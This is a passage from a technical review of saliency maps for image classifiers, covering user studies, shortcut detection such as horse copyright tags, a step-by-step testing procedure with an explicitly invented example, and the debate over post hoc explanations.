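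Participants' calibration did not improve steadily over the fifteen pictures. Average trust fell by about 0.03 from the first picture to the last, but this decline was no longer significant after accounting for the instructions. These results are weak evidence about whether people can learn from experience, because the researchers did not tell participants which predictions were right. The statistical models for changes in calibration over time also did not give reliable results.

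Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so all three probably reflect much the same general impression.

The study also can't show what the heatmaps contributed, because all five groups saw them. Separating the heatmaps' effect from that of the scores would require another group that received the same instructions and two scores but no heatmap.

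## Where saliency maps help and how to use them with care

Saliency maps have been most consistently useful for helping people find faults in a classifier, especially reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training images but is irrelevant to the task, such as snow in the background of wolf photos.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart,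 both before and after seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs.

After seeing the explanations, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. However, all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and no comparison group answered twice without explanations. Being asked again may itself make people suspicious. But Colin and colleagues, who used comparison groups and recruited people online, also found their largest benefit with huskies and wolves.

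Ribeiro and colleagues also tested lay users, but with text. One classifier scored 94.0% on messages from the same source as its training data but only 57.3% on a separate collection of texts about religion. Another, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The worse classifier would look better on the usual test, which uses messages from the same source, but people who saw explanations usually chose the better one. This may be easier with text, because a highlighted word has a meaning of its own, whereas people have to guess what mattered about a highlighted patch of an image.

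In the best-known real case, a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used a public set of 9,963 photographs to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patterns. Both were very accurate. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag there.

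Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but left the network's output almost unchanged. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the contest that used these photographs had overlooked the tags for years. The photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr, where horse pictures often had a watermark. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a quite different model learned to tell horse photographs from other pictures, and its heatmaps also highlighted the watermarks, along with bars and fences.

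People can still miss a shortcut when they look at maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, then used software to group similar maps. The groups revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of the picture to make it square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Filling the edges differently strongly affected the network's output.

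### Doubt without rejection

People don't necessarily reject a model when its saliency map marks a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants rated whether they would recommend each model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With maps from plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both.

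Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. The comparison had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added such a group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). About half of their 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the model might use a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

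| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 without making people more sceptical of the sound model. That is useful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about the shortcut model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores leaned towards rejecting it.

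The same researchers found that maps can also highlight a shortcut the network does not use. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays and, for one network, pasted a hospital tag onto all the training images of one age group. They then compared maps of tagged X-rays with a mask that marked only the tag. For plain gradients, the similarity was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. For guided backpropagation, it was 0.81 and 0.61. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. When the shortcut was a blurred background, even someone who knew about it could not reliably detect it from the maps.

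An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at X-rays without one, and saliency maps of those images can't highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and is more hopeful that some can.

### What developers do with maps

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five developers who use heatmaps at work. All five had found cases in which a network relied on something unreasonable. One thought it more important for a network to use the right part of an image than to score well on the test images, since no test set covers every case. But the developers also found it exhausting to search for faults without a systematic method. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods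 be Used to Support Bug Identification*, likewise found that practitioners combine visual and textual explanations in no standard order and need tools that guide them.

Such an informal search is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. One developer in the interviews said he explores his data if a mistake is unreasonable. Someone who investigates only strange maps will miss plausible ones that are unfaithful.

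Sun and colleagues built a tool that lets developers mark the image areas a network should use, then retrains the network to use them. Twelve experienced developers used it to correct a gender classifier and got better accuracy and more reasonable maps than with existing techniques. The accuracy gain is the more convincing result, because the training directly rewarded reasonable maps.

### A test with an ideal map

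Maps did not clearly help in two other development tasks. For *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited people with machine learning experience. In one task, participants chose between a network that detects buses and trains and one that had learned from wrong labels to detect cars, vans and trucks. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. The researchers tested SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an artificial "oracle" map, which followed simple rules and nearly revealed the answer.

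| Maps shown | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, with examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, with examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, with examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, with examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, with examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, with examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

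No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple tests. The percentages are consistent with groups of only six or seven people, and each has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. It also didn't involve shortcuts.

The oracle result is more worrying than the lack of significance. Even with a map designed to reveal the answer, people chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time, and they interpreted the map in widely different ways. In the blurring task, maps may also have distracted people from the simple rule that pictures without a bus or train kept their label. Of the people without maps, 83.3% mentioned the rule, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

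### A procedure for checking a suspicion

These results suggest using a map to decide what to test, and then running the test. Each step below guards against a particular mistake.

1. Write down the question before looking at more maps, along with a result that would count against the suspicion. This limits confirmation bias. It also narrows the choice of method, because a gradient describes tiny changes and occlusion describes removal.
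2. Fix the output, the baseline and the size of the features. Otherwise two maps may differ only because of these choices.
3. Use at least two methods with different weaknesses, and repeat any method that involves chance with several random seeds. A region that disappears with a new seed is not a finding.
4. Compute the same maps for copies of the network with random settings. If the region is just as prominent there, the map is no evidence that the network learned to use it.
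5. Edit the region in many images and count how often the prediction changes. This is the only step that tests the suspicion directly.
6. Report all the settings, so that somebody else can repeat the work.

Someone who already suspects a specific problem can go straight to the edits. Otherwise, software can search a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar maps, and *Shared Interest* (2022) sorts images by how well their maps match areas that people have marked. Sorting quickly finds maps that highlight areas outside the object, but it won't flag a network that relies on the wrong feature within the object.

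### The procedure applied to a copyright tag

Suppose a network sorts photographs into 20 classes, and its developer notices that Grad-CAM highlights the lower left corner of several horse pictures, where there is a copyright tag. The highlighted regions are too coarse to separate the tag from the grass around it. The numbers in this example are invented.

The developer suspects that the tag makes the network classify the image as "horse". If covering the tag has no more effect than covering an equally large patch of grass, the suspicion is wrong. The developer measures the effect on the "horse" score minus the highest other score, which cancels any amount the network adds to all scores. Because the letters are black, a black baseline would hide their effect, so the developer fills covered regions with texture from their surroundings. The whole tag is treated as one of 40 superpixels.

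Occlusion ranks the tag first, and LIME ranks it in the top three with each of five seeds. In ten copies of the network with random settings, the tag ranks from 5th to 30th, so its sharp edges alone don't explain its high rank in the trained network.

Of the 500 horse pictures in the test set, 100 have the tag. The network recognises 95 of these, but only 280 of the 400 without a tag (70%). The developer then edits the 100 tagged pictures. When the tag is removed, the network recognises 70 of them. When a patch of grass is replaced instead, the network still recognises 94. The overall accuracy of 75% had hidden the problem because the test pictures contain the same tags as the training pictures.

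The opposite edit is to paste the tag onto 200 photographs without horses that the network had labelled correctly. Suppose 124 of them change to "horse", while a plain grey rectangle of the same size changes only 4. Adebayo and colleagues call the share that changes to the suspected class the spurious score:

spurious score = pictures that change to "horse" when the tag is added / pictures tested = 124/200 = 0.62

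They counted a model as reliant on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85 and as free of it if it scored below 0.1. A score of 0.62 means the tag often, but not always, decides the answer. Both edits are necessary because a network might use the tag only together with a horse-like shape. In that case, removing the tag from horse pictures would change the answer, but pasting it onto a car would not.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such work. The next table applies it to the LIME maps in this example.

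| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | 20-class network; "horse" score minus the highest other score |
| Features and display | 40 superpixels, with the tag as one; signed values, no clipping |
| Baseline | texture from the surroundings |
| Meaning of "absent" | random sets of superpixels replaced with that texture |
| Path or sampling | 2,000 altered copies per map |
| Mathematical guarantees | attributions need not add up to the change in output |
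| Approximation and seeds | five seeds; tag always in the top three |
| Randomisation check | tag ranks 5th to 30th in ten random networks |
| Faithfulness and stability | 95 horses recognised with the tag, 70 without; maps also stable under slight noise |
| Known weaknesses | altered pictures look unnatural; results depend on the superpixels |

The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It also allows general measures of faithfulness such as deletion scores, which can rank random noise highly. Editing the suspected feature gives better evidence for a specific claim. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causes. An attribution of 0.3 doesn't mean that raising the feature by one unit would raise the output by 0.3, or that the feature matters outside the model.

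### When the methods agree and are wrong

Matching saliency maps can seem to confirm one another independently when the methods behind them share the same flaw. Schlegel and Hänsch repeat a warning from Krishna and colleagues that methods can agree closely and all be wrong.

Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by a black strip at the edge of the picture, and all the methods use black as the baseline for "absent". Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion with a strip-shaped patch and Shapley values then all give the strip a score of zero, because it already matches the baseline. The four scores agree, but they are wrong because the network relies on the strip.

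Averaging the maps can't correct this, since the average of four zeros is zero. If each attribution consists of the right value, an error b that all methods share and a random error of typical size s, the average of n maps has

error ≈ b, plus or minus s/√n

If the shared error b and the random error s are both 0.3, averaging nine maps reduces the random error to 0.1 but leaves the shared error at 0.3, so the averaged map looks cleaner but is still wrong. Averaging maps from different methods also combines measurements of different things. Changing the strip's colour in a few hundred pictures would reveal the fault that none of the four maps showed.

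### What to show lay users

The safer default is to show no map to someone who has to accept or reject a single prediction. In the experiments with ImageNet and dog photographs, maps did little to help lay users tell right labels from wrong ones. A provider who wants to include a map should first test how well the intended users judge both right and wrong predictions with and without it. Ratings of satisfaction or trust are not enough to show that the map helps.

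Saliency maps are better suited to lay people who have to judge the model as a whole, have time to compare many pictures and can see the correct answers. The online participants in the husky task worked under these conditions. The choice of examples also matters. Lay users picked the better classifier more often when Ribeiro and colleagues showed them texts selected to cover different important words than when the texts were selected at random.

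A caption can at least correct the most likely misreadings. For an occlusion map of a skin lesion, it could read: "Red marks the areas where covering the picture lowered the melanoma score most. It does not show what in those areas affected the score, or whether the result is right. Every picture has a red area, even a picture of healthy skin." The caption's last sentence is true only if the software scales each map separately. The caption should also give the program's error rate on similar pictures, because that bears more directly on whether to believe the result.

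Changing the wording alone probably won't help much, since the warning about unstable predictions in the melanoma experiment had only a small and inconsistent effect on trust. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) explores interactive explanations as a remedy for static ones that are hard to interpret. A simple version would let users cover any part of the picture they want to test and see how the score changes.

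### Alternatives to maps

Seeing similar training images helped lay users more than Grad-CAM did with everyday objects, but not with dog breeds. Another method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. In the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people using this method gave both sound and faulty models a median rating of 3, so it didn't help them distinguish the two.

Explanations from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a concept-based method, did better in that experiment. TCAV starts with example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates them from other pictures. The TCAV score is the share of pictures of a class for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class. If the step would raise the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score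 for stripes is 0.8.

Unlike a heatmap, TCAV shows which concepts matter, and it raised fewer false alarms about shortcuts. But someone has to supply the concepts first. A chart that lists "hospital tag" as a concept nearly gives people the answer, which may be why TCAV worked best for participants who had been warned. TCAV also did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

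Models built to be interpretable don't need a separate explanation. Some compare parts of a picture with parts of training images and base the prediction on these comparisons. In Kim, Watkins and colleagues' *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), participants preferred part-based explanations to the other existing kinds because part-based ones resemble human reasoning. But preference is weak evidence that an explanation helps, since the doctors who judged chest X-rays liked written explanations best and made more mistakes with them when the model was wrong.

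### Drop the maps or keep them with limits

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. Like Rudin, they argue that no separate explanation can completely match an opaque model. They propose that experts verify and certify a system's outputs, researchers develop firmer scientific foundations, designers adapt systems to particular groups of users, and developers study a model's internals without claiming to explain the world.

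The argument about faithfulness is strongest against methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. It is weaker against a plain gradient, which is computed from the model itself and measures exactly how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the picture. A gradient map is still incomplete, and people misread it.

Sarpong and Commey would keep all the methods and require researchers to state the assumptions behind each map. Adebayo and colleagues would use maps to confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut someone already suspects, looking at pictures that contain the shortcut and at maps for the class associated with it. The disagreement with Afroogh and colleagues is smaller than it sounds, because they accept that such tools are useful for debugging and direct their criticism at explanations meant to create trust. Evidence from lay users supports that criticism.

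Saliency maps can reveal faults that checking a classifier's outputs misses. The horse classifier passed the usual test because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. Testing it on untagged horse pictures from another source would have exposed the fault, but someone first needed a reason to collect them, and in this case the heatmap provided it.
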